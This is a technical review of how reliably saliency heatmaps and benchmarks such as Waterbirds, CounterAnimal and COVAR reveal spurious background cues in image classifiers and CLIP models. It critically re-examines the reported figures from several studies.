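Later work on the same task shows that bias scores based on such maps can be unreliable. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) counted Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the face or head as signs of bias, and maps that highlighted clothing or a stethoscope as unbiased. When the maps were imperfect, one score based on this sorting greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased model.

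Grad-CAM has also suggested a cue that nobody planted in medical images. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 convolutional networks to tell melanomas from moles. They inspected a random selection of the networks with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Some maps highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, which have no diagnostic meaning.

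In one example, two networks with equal overall performance classified the same melanoma differently. One identified it correctly with a confidence of 0.999, while the other classified it as a mole with a confidence of 0.996. The second network's maps highlighted the corners of the image, and Young and colleagues concluded that it had learned a spurious correlation. That is plausible, but they had no ground truth to check it against, and they don't report cropping the corners to see whether the diagnosis changed. They also found that most of the maps didn't clearly show anything clinically meaningful, and warned that inspecting maps by eye would become impractical for large test sets.

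### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a background cue by pasting every bird in their training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. On pictures of sky or bamboo without an animal, the network still gave the label that went with the background 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the cue.

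They then computed heatmaps with 15 methods for 190 pictures and compared them with two versions of the correct heatmap. The strict version has all the heat on the background and none on the animal. The relaxed version is the method's own heatmap for the background without an animal, with the area where the animal would be blanked out. They made the comparisons with the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images.

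The methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed answer. Against the strict answer, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. A random map had almost zero similarity to the methods' maps, so the heatmaps respond to the planted background.

The high relaxed scores are weaker evidence than they look, because each method's map is scored against a partly blanked copy of itself. A map that is dark almost everywhere would closely match such a copy. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the picture, had the best relaxed score (0.98) but one of the two lowest strict scores (0.075).

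To test whether people could use the maps, the researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and heatmaps, then said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend selling the model. The table gives the median ratings for three kinds of heatmap. "Gradient" is the size of the score's gradient at each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages such gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

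| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with a background cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With two of the three methods, participants rated the model with the background cue clearly lower than the normal one. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended it. Most said that the heatmap didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, yet they rejected the model less firmly than the other defective models. They judged the model trained on wrong labels overwhelmingly by its predictions. The study suggests that people treat a wrong answer as stronger evidence of a defect than a strange heatmap. This is a problem for detecting spurious correlations, because a model that uses one is often right.

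### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Two years later, largely the same team asked whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand dataset, for example, they added the tag to X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

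To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if less than 10%. They then compared heatmaps in three ways, again using structural similarity.

- **Known cue:** how closely the spurious model's map for an image with the cue matches an ideal map, with heat only on the cue. A high score is good.
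- **Unknown cue:** how closely the spurious model's map for an image without the cue matches the normal model's map for the same image. A high score is bad, because nothing would alert the user.
- **False alarm:** how closely the normal model's map for an image with the cue matches the spurious model's map for it. A high score is bad, because the map would suggest reliance where there is none. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map instead.

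The results for the tag in hand X-rays were as follows.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. With the plain gradient, the match with the ideal map was 0.65 for the spurious model and 0.56 for the normal one. For dog photographs with a tag, the normal model's match was higher, at 0.76 against 0.71 for the spurious model. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, at least with this method.

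Guided backpropagation scored best on the known cue but worst on false alarms. This fits its failure in the model-randomisation check, since a method that mostly traces edges will outline a tag whatever the model has learned.

Some of the false alarms may reflect a real effect of the tag. The researchers classed a model as normal because the tag rarely changed its predicted label, but the tag could still have shifted its class scores.

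The figures for the unknown cue are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps did not reveal the hidden tag. Yet by their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so three of the four methods produced rather different maps for the two models. This difference may be unrelated to the tag, because separately trained models often have different maps, as Young and colleagues found for melanoma networks with identical performance. A comparison between two normal models would have shown how much difference to expect. Also, a user who has only the faulty model has no normal map for comparison.

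Even the known-cue scores were low for the blurred background, at 0.13 to 0.21 for hand X-rays and no more than 0.35 on any dataset. But the appendix also gives figures of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the size of this failure is uncertain.

### What users did with and without a warning

In the 2022 study, the researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influence-function results, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag". Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

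| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious model 3, one point lower than those who saw only predictions. The maps reduced their confidence in the model, but not enough for them to reject it. Adding the warning didn't improve this result. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rated the spurious model below the midpoint.

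These participants were less expert than the students in the wolf study. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 of the 200 had no familiarity with the field. The two studies' results may differ partly for this reason and partly because snow is easier to notice than some of the planted cues.

### Grad-CAM and transformers are missing from the controlled tests

| Study | Heatmap methods | Models | Known planted cue |
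|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | LIME | Logistic regression on features from a convolutional network | Yes |
| Doctors and nurses | Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | No |
| Melanomas | Grad-CAM, Kernel SHAP | 30 convolutional networks | No |
| Birds and dogs (2020) | 15 methods, without Grad-CAM | Small convolutional network | Yes |
| Tag, stripes and blur (2022) | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | Small convolutional network, ResNet-50 | Yes |

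None of the studies with a planted cue tested Grad-CAM, and none of the five tested a transformer. Applying their results to Grad-CAM on a vision transformer is therefore an extrapolation.

Grad-CAM may have similar problems, because it can brighten a region that has strong activations but no effect on the score, and a high-contrast tag may well be such a region. A small tag may also occupy only one or two patches of a 14 by 14 grid. However, Grad-CAM passed the randomisation check that guided backpropagation failed, so it may be less prone to highlighting a tag that the model ignores. Repeating the 2022 experiment with Grad-CAM on a ViT-B/16 would settle the question and require fairly few resources.

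### Why an unknown cue is hard to find

Grad-CAM can only show features that are active in the picture, because a channel with an activation of zero adds nothing to the map, however large its weight. Suppose one model has a weight of 0.5 for feathers and 5 for a watermark, while another has 0.5 for feathers and 0 for the watermark. Their maps are identical for a picture of a bird without a watermark, so the first model's reliance on the watermark appears only if someone checks a picture that has one.

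Finding a rare cue may require checking many pictures. If 1% of the pictures contain the cue, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. It takes about 300 pictures to raise the chance to 95%. The user must also look at the map for the class that the cue supports. In the hand X-rays, the tag supported only the pre-puberty class, so maps for the other four classes may not show it.

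Even with the right picture and label, the user has to recognise the cue when the heatmap highlights it. Heat on the edge of an X-ray stands out, but heat on a patch of bone could reflect a sign of disease or a scanner artefact. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin avoided this difficulty in an earlier experiment on LIME. They added artificial features to their data and simulated a user who knew which features these were and marked any that appeared in an explanation as untrustworthy. LIME did well at helping this user pick the better of two classifiers.

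Cues with no particular location are even harder to expose, because a heatmap shows only where the evidence is. Blur, brightness, colour balance and scanner grain are spread over the whole picture. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a likely case, in which Grad-CAM was applied to networks that identified with high accuracy which dataset a chest X-ray came from. In two versions of the task, the maps fell on a range of anatomical structures and looked almost random. The paper suggests that the networks were using pixel intensity and texture. If so, the maps correctly showed that the evidence was everywhere, but a user would probably have dismissed them as noise.

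### Heatmaps as a check on a suspected cue

Heatmaps can still be useful despite all this. Adebayo and colleagues recommend a narrower use, in which a user who suspects a visible cue computes maps for images that contain it and for the label it would support. In their experiments, maps computed this way did fall on the tag and the stripes. The snow in the wolf pictures met the same conditions.

The ideal map in these tests may also be too strict. If a model uses the bones as well as the tag, a faithful map would highlight both and score below 1.

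The false alarms are a more serious problem for this defence because they occur in the situation the procedure recommends. A heatmap that highlights the tag can't confirm that the model relies on it if a model that ignores the tag produces nearly the same heatmap. Once users know which tag to suspect, they can test reliance more directly by pasting the tag onto other images and counting how many labels change. The researchers used this test to decide which models were spurious.

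The heatmap is more useful earlier, when the user has many images and doesn't yet suspect a particular cue. Looking at a few dozen maps takes little time and sometimes reveals something odd, like the dark corners in the melanoma photographs. A false alarm does little harm if the user follows it up by editing the image. But a set of maps that looks normal is weak evidence that the model uses no hidden cue.

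### Salient ImageNet

In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for cues systematically across 232 ImageNet classes. They listed the features a model uses and asked people which ones belong to the object.

1. They took a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input. Individual neurons in the last hidden layer of such networks often respond to things people can recognise.
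2. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight for the class, and kept the five neurons with the highest products.
3. They showed crowd workers the five pictures that activated each neuron most, with heatmaps for the neuron and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more strongly.
4. Five workers decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose one of the last two, the neuron counted as spurious.

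The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious.

The heatmaps are used more narrowly here than usual, to show what a single neuron responds to. The neuron's weight separately shows that it matters for the class. People don't have to guess the cue in advance, but they still have to recognise it.

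Singla and Feizi then tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on the same features by adding noise to the regions the neurons marked. For "drake", a male duck, accuracy was 95.4% on the original images. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Noise is an artificial change, but the same kind of noise did far less harm on the bird, so this result is much stronger evidence of background reliance than a heatmap that highlights a lake.

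The method misses some cues. Singla and Feizi note that it may not find cues that have no location in the image, such as gender. They also examined only five neurons per class. Spurious neurons were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three, so there are probably more at lower ranks. Neuhaus and colleagues, who look for patterns across many neurons, found spurious features in 46 classes, including "freight car" and "hummingbird", for which an earlier single-neuron method had reported none.

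### Graffiti, bird feeders and concept circuits

Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, so the class is a convenient test case for newer methods. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) splits a transformer's tokens into features that people can name and traces which features feed into a class. In a ViT, the features traced for "freight car" included graffiti as well as container and wheel.

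The researchers also switched off the spurious features they found in seven ImageNet classes. This made the model better at distinguishing pictures of the real object from pictures that contain only the cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. This is good evidence that the model used those features. But earlier work had already reported cues in all seven classes, and the researchers chose a picture containing the cue each time, so they were confirming suspected cues rather than discovering new ones.

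In September 2026, Chen, Li and Peng went further in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* by flagging cues automatically. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a transformer's small two-layer networks using only a few active features at a time. The learned weights between these features form what they call a concept circuit. For a given class, they picked a feature that strongly raises the class's score. For every feature connected to it, they then compared the weight of the connection with how often the two features are active in the same picture.

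| | Rarely active together | Often active together |
|---|---|---|
| High weight | Spurious | Causal |
| Low weight | Not flagged | Not discriminative |

On a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti as a cue for "freight car" and a bird feeder as a cue for "hummingbird". Earlier researchers had found the same cues, which is encouraging. But two classes are a small test, and the agreement doesn't show how many of the method's other flags would be false alarms.

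The rule also seems likely to miss the most common kind of background cue. If most photographs of ducks show water and the model gives water a high weight, water counts as causal in the table. Chen, Li and Peng combine pictures from three datasets to reduce the bias of any one of them. This helps if the cue is found only in ImageNet, but the other two datasets presumably also show ducks on water.

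A high weight between features that rarely occur together can also be an accident of how the network stores them. The researchers acknowledge this problem and normally multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together. When they disabled the ten concepts with the highest adjusted weights, the ViT's average accuracy on 50 classes fell from 70% to 44%. Disabling the ten with the highest unadjusted weights lowered it only to 60%. The flagging is automatic, but a person still has to look at pictures to work out that a feature stands for graffiti.

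Chen, Li and Peng also tried to remove background features from a classifier built on CLIP, using Waterbirds, a set of pictures that pairs bird types with matching or mismatched backgrounds. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. They chose which features to remove by comparing pictures with water and land backgrounds, so they had to know the cue for this part of the work. They report results only for birds on land, so the classifier may just have become more likely to predict "waterbird". Results for landbirds on water would help to rule that out.

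### An attention head that finds text on chest X-rays

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026), Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for cues by running chest X-rays through a ViT-B/16 and searching its 144 attention heads for any that focused unusually strongly on one patch. On the first X-ray they examined, the head that stood out put 34.6% of the class token's attention on a single patch in the top-left corner, where the hospital had printed some text.

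In 123 of 200 X-rays (62%), this head gave the corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre. To check that the text was responsible, the researchers painted over the corner with realistic-looking tissue. Attention to the lungs then rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

They then disabled the head in a transformer trained to diagnose chest conditions. If the classifier relied on the head to read the text, its diagnoses should have changed more often for the affected images. They changed in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two further heads with focused attention raised these rates to 9.8% and 11.7%. Neither difference between the affected images and the others was statistically significant.

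Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that removing a few heads has no visible effect because other parts of the network also carry the information about the text. They say that tests of the model's output can't detect this mechanism. A simpler explanation, that the classifier attends to the text but doesn't use it for the diagnosis, fits the results equally well. This head's attention map would be bright on the text in either case.

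The head already attended to the corner text in a model trained only on ImageNet, so that behaviour can't have come from a correlation between hospital text and disease. The behaviour survived further training on 200 X-rays, with 121 of the 123 affected images still affected. The researchers suggest that training reinforced it because the text helps to predict disease, but it would also survive if training gave the model no reason to change it.

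A more direct test would check whether painting over the text changed the diagnosis. They already had the edited images, and they report how the head's attention changed but not whether the diagnosis did. If the diagnoses stayed the same, the bright corner would wrongly suggest that this classifier relies on the text, however consistently the head attends to that corner.

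## How much zero-shot classifiers rely on background

Nobody planted a known cue in CLIP's training data, and 400 million web images are too many to check by eye. Researchers have therefore studied CLIP's reliance on background mainly by comparing its accuracy on different backgrounds. The tests all show that CLIP relies on the background to some degree, but their estimates differ widely. Much of the difference comes from the choice of labels and pictures and the rule for attributing an error to the background.

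### Waterbirds

Waterbirds tests whether a classifier can tell waterbirds from landbirds, using birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the training split, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, so an ordinary classifier trained on it can learn to use the background as a cue. A zero-shot classifier is not trained on these pictures.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP for all four combinations.

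| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Accuracy is 18.2 points lower for waterbirds and 8.6 points lower for landbirds when the background is wrong. Each comparison keeps the type of bird the same, so it isolates the effect of the background fairly well.

Most studies report only the worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four figures. This number reflects both reliance on the background and any general preference for one label. A model that always answered "landbird" would have a worst-group accuracy of 0% without using the background.

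The wording of the labels also differs between studies. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, gave CLIP the names of bird species and then sorted its answers into landbirds and waterbirds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, used only "a landbird" and "a waterbird". Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, also used the two class names.

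| CLIP model | Labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Bird species | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Bird species | 72.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | Landbird, waterbird | 38.1% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | Landbird, waterbird | 31.5% |

The largest model has the lowest score, so the labels probably affect the score a lot. "Landbird" is a rare word, and "waterbird" contains the word "water", which may move its text vector closer to the vectors of lake images. The models also had different training data, so isolating the effect of the labels would require running one model with both sets.

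The ViT-bigG/14 model classified 60.0% of all the pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing between two labels, so its low score may partly reflect trouble with the labels. The same model did much better on Spawrious, the benchmark of generated dog pictures, where its worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4% over six tests. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the higher accuracy to the many dog photographs in the model's training data and to weaker links between those breeds and particular backgrounds. Familiar labels such as "corgi" and "labrador" may also have helped.

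Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model that answers questions about pictures, reached 70.6% on Waterbirds when prompted to ignore the background, and did significantly worse without that instruction. For comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds reached 74.9%, or 33.4% if its training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds.

Removing the background gives more direct evidence. When Rubinstein and colleagues put each bird on a plain grey background and cropped the picture around it, the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 rose from 83.6% to 96.7%. Cropping also makes the bird larger, which could explain part of the gain. But accuracy also rose from 79.8% to 89.1% with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input and needs no cropping.

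### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal from ordinary photographs.

1. They took animal names from ImageNet and collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife.
2. They discarded unclear photographs and labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand, using 14 types such as snow, grass and sky.
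3. They classified the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. The model chose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names.
4. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The result has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Some of the differences are very large.

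| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Across all the animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy group to 37.0% on the hard group. This drop overstates the effect, because Wang and colleagues used the same model's mistakes to choose the groups. Two other CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data lost about 24 points. All 21 CLIP models in the main comparison lost at least 9.4 points.

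Wang and colleagues also tested models trained on ImageNet and concluded that they were more robust than CLIP models to the cues in CounterAnimal. The table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet models that have nearly equal accuracy on the easy group.

| Easy accuracy | CLIP model and training data | Drop (points) | ImageNet model | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | VGG-11 | 17.3 |
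| 81% | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 17.6 | ResNet-50 | 15.4 |
| 85% | ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | ViT-B/16 | 10.0 |
| 89% | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 9.4 | ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 |

CLIP loses more in three of the four pairs, by about 2 to 5 points. But the test consists of photographs that were hard for a CLIP model, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage. A test built from an ImageNet model's mistakes might favour CLIP instead.

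*From What to How* (2025) found the opposite. It measured how well models separate pictures of a real object from pictures that contain only a misleading cue, and CLIP did better than linear classifiers. The test cases included 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet. The two results suggest that CLIP and ImageNet classifiers rely on partly different cues, but they don't show which relies more on the background overall.

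### How much of the CounterAnimal drop comes from the background

The easy and hard photographs probably differ in more than their backgrounds, in which case the drop doesn't measure background reliance alone. For example, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded.

Rubinstein and colleagues checked this by putting the animals from both groups on a plain grey background. The drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained. The estimate is rough, because an imperfect outline can leave in some of the original background or cut off part of the animal.

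Agarwal and colleagues applied their overlap rule to CCI heatmaps for the wrong labels. By this rule, the background caused 6.7% of ViT-B/16's errors on CounterAnimal and 9.1% on ImageNet. For the remaining errors, they used a language model to judge from the class names whether the true and predicted classes look alike. Confusions between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah, made up 60.4% of errors on CounterAnimal and 46.6% on ImageNet.

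Agarwal and colleagues don't say what these percentages are out of, but they must be shares of errors. CLIP misclassified only 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so one kind of error can't account for 60.4% of all photographs. Multiplying the shares by the error rates gives the last row of the table.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs misclassified | 32.1% | 46.6% |
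| Share of errors that are background-driven | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| Background-driven errors, as a share of all photographs | 2.0% | 3.4% |

The third row is the relevant one for a difference in accuracy. It shows that background-driven errors are about 70% more common in the hard group, but this increase of 1.4 points explains only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise the second row, where the shares are nearly the same for both groups.

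In the grey-background test, by contrast, the background explained about 43% of the gap. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the difference, but the rule for labelling errors may also miss many cases. The invented numbers below show how CLIP's similarity scores for a polar bear on grass might split up.

| Label | From the bear | From the grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
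| "Polar bear" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| "Brown bear" | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

CLIP classifies the image as "brown bear". The heatmap for that label is almost entirely on the bear, and the predicted and correct classes look alike, so the error counts as a confusion between similar classes, even though CLIP would have classified the image correctly without the grass.

The background is most likely to determine the prediction when two classes look alike, so many of the errors in the largest category may also depend on it. The rule can also overcount background errors, especially for small objects. Still, 6.7% is probably an underestimate of the share of errors that a different background would correct.

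### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues then built their own dataset, COVAR, to vary the background while keeping the object the same. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model, Emu2, place each object in 20 settings, including a savanna, a snowy landscape and a living room, which gave 33,000 pictures. They also made 11 altered versions of each, including flipped, rotated and shrunken ones, for a total of 396,000.

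CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the pictures with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small river birds). The pattern was broadly similar in other CLIP models. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) similarly found that 89 models of many kinds tended to depend most on spurious features for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between models.

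The 23.78 points may include effects of the editing itself as well as background reliance, because the comparison is with unedited photographs. Emu2 was instructed to leave the object intact, but an editing model may still alter fine details, such as the markings that distinguish one lizard from another. As with Xiao and colleagues' pasted pictures, a fairer comparison would use edited pictures on both sides. COVAR contains such pairs, such as a zebra on a savanna and the same zebra in a living room.

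By the heatmap rule, 15.6% of ViT-B/16's errors on the new backgrounds were background-driven, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. Accuracy was 52.2%, so these errors made up about 7.5% of all the pictures. Even if no errors on the original photographs were background-driven, these would explain less than a third of the drop in accuracy. The rest must come from damage done by the editing, or from background effects that the rule misses.

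CLIP's wrong answers are more informative. Agarwal and colleagues pooled its predictions for each background and found that it often answered "locomotive" or "bullet train" for pictures with railway tracks, even when the object was unrelated. Damage to the object could cause errors, but it wouldn't explain why they fit the new background. However, Emu2 may sometimes have drawn a train on the tracks, which could also explain these answers.

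### When the object is small

In one set of COVAR pictures, generated scenery around the object makes it smaller by up to a factor of eight. The table shows results for two CLIP models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered set of web images. The last row is again the error rate multiplied by the share.

| | ViT-B/16, normal size | ViT-B/16, small | ViT-B/32, normal size | ViT-B/32, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
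| Pictures misclassified | 44.3% | 72.8% | 44.2% | 75.8% |
| Background-driven share of errors | 14.2% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| Background-driven errors, as a share of all pictures | 6.3% | 22.2% | 10.4% | 38.4% |

In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant at normal size but classified the shrunken version, on a railway track, as a freight car. Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the increase in the background-driven share of errors. Showing the object from a new angle reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy to about the same level but raised that share only to 15.7%.

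Two features of the test exaggerate the effect. The overlap rule favours the background when the object is small, and some objects may be too small to recognise. If the scene becomes eight times as wide, an animal that was 112 pixels across shrinks to 14, narrower than one patch. Relying on the background because the animal is unrecognisable is a different problem from relying on it when the animal is clearly visible.

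### Patch size, model size and training data

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce background reliance. Their DataComp models fit this, but OpenAI's do not. When only the background was changed, the share of errors driven by the background was 14.0% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 15.6% for its ViT-B/16. ViT-B/32, which has the larger patches, had the lower share in seven of the eight sets of pictures.

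Patch size also affects the heatmap measurement. The DataComp ViT-B/32 divides an image into 64 patches and the ViT-B/16 into 196, so a larger share of the ViT-B/32's heatmap cells contain both object and background. CounterAnimal avoids this problem because it measures the drop in accuracy instead of using heatmaps. Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches reduced that drop from 23.5 to 16.5 points for OpenAI's models, from 22.2 to 16.1 for DataComp's and from 15.5 to 10.0 for models trained on ImageNet. Smaller patches probably do reduce reliance on background, although some of the improvement may come from recognising the animals better.

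The two benchmarks disagree more clearly about model size and training data. DFN-2B, like DataComp-1B, is a strictly filtered set of web images.

| Model | Training data | CounterAnimal drop (points) | Background-driven share of COVAR errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 16.0 | 16.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 12.6 | 16.4% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 10.6 | 17.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 15.1 | 17.1% |
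| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 10.2 | 15.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 9.4 | 15.7% |

Larger models and filtered data both considerably reduce the drop on CounterAnimal but hardly change the background-driven share on COVAR. For model size, this is probably because the hard photographs are hard for several reasons, and a larger model handles all of them better.

The grey-background test suggests that filtering training data reduces background reliance. Removing the background cut the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by 6.5 points but left the drop for the DataComp version at about 10. Without backgrounds, the two models had similar drops, so most of the difference between them on the original photographs seems to come from the background. This test compares only two models, and their training data differed in more than the filtering.

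Training on LAION-2B instead of the much smaller LAION-400M reduced the ViT-B/16's CounterAnimal drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset can contain the same biases.

### Removing background information from CLIP

Researchers can remove background information from the image embedding, rather than from the picture itself, and see whether the label changes. Zhao, Li and colleagues did this with a ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds.

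1. They split the embeddings into 50 directions, chosen so that each picture has a high value on only a few of them.
2. They compared each direction with short texts that combine a type of bird with a type of background. If the best-matching texts shared a background but named different birds, they treated the direction as a background concept.
3. They set the background concepts to zero, rebuilt each embedding from the remaining directions and classified it as usual.

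| Embedding | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 38.1% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 directions | 85.5% | 39.0% |
| Rebuilt without background concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% |

The worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6 points. The middle row is a control, and it shows that rebuilding the embedding alone has almost no effect. The gain must therefore come from removing those directions, which is causal evidence that the information in them had been producing wrong labels.

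It is less certain that the directions contain only background. Removing them might also make the model favour one of the two labels less, which would raise the worst group's accuracy even if the background still mattered just as much. Zhao, Li and colleagues don't say which group was the worst, so their results can't rule this out.

How researchers specify the background can also change the result drastically. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) removed a single background direction from each embedding and compared several ways of finding that direction. The table shows the results for CLIP with a vision transformer.

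| Source of the background direction | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text for land or a body of water | 17.5% |
| Random photograph of a scene | 42.7% |
| Text for the specific scene, such as a lake or forest | 46.6% |
| Photograph of the same broad type of background | 54.8% |
| Photograph of the same specific scene | 57.9% |

The text for a body of water may overlap with the text for "waterbird", so removing it could also remove part of what separates the two labels. A low score after this edit therefore doesn't show that CLIP relied on the background.

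Changing the label prompts can improve accuracy without changing the image embedding. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) added background words to the prompts for both types of bird and averaged the resulting text vectors for each type. Suitable words, such as "ocean", raised both worst-group and average accuracy. This may be because the added words give both labels similar background content, which largely cancels out when CLIP compares the labels.

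### Whether the cues come from web data

Wang and colleagues compare models to argue that CLIP associates polar bears with snow because its training pictures show them together. CLIP models trained on different web collections all do worse on the hard photographs, while ImageNet models mostly lose less accuracy, as do CLIP models trained on filtered data. These comparisons suggest that the cues come from web data, but none of them measures how often polar bears appear on snow in that data.

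Wang and colleagues also prove that contrastive training can produce such a cue. Their simplified model has two labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and two features. The object feature has mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_o$. The background feature has mean $\mu a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$, where $a$ is the type of background and equals $y$ with probability $p$. Both encoders are linear. On pictures whose background conflicts with the label, apart from a term that vanishes for large datasets, the error rate is at least

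$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma_o^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_o^2)^2\sigma_o^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

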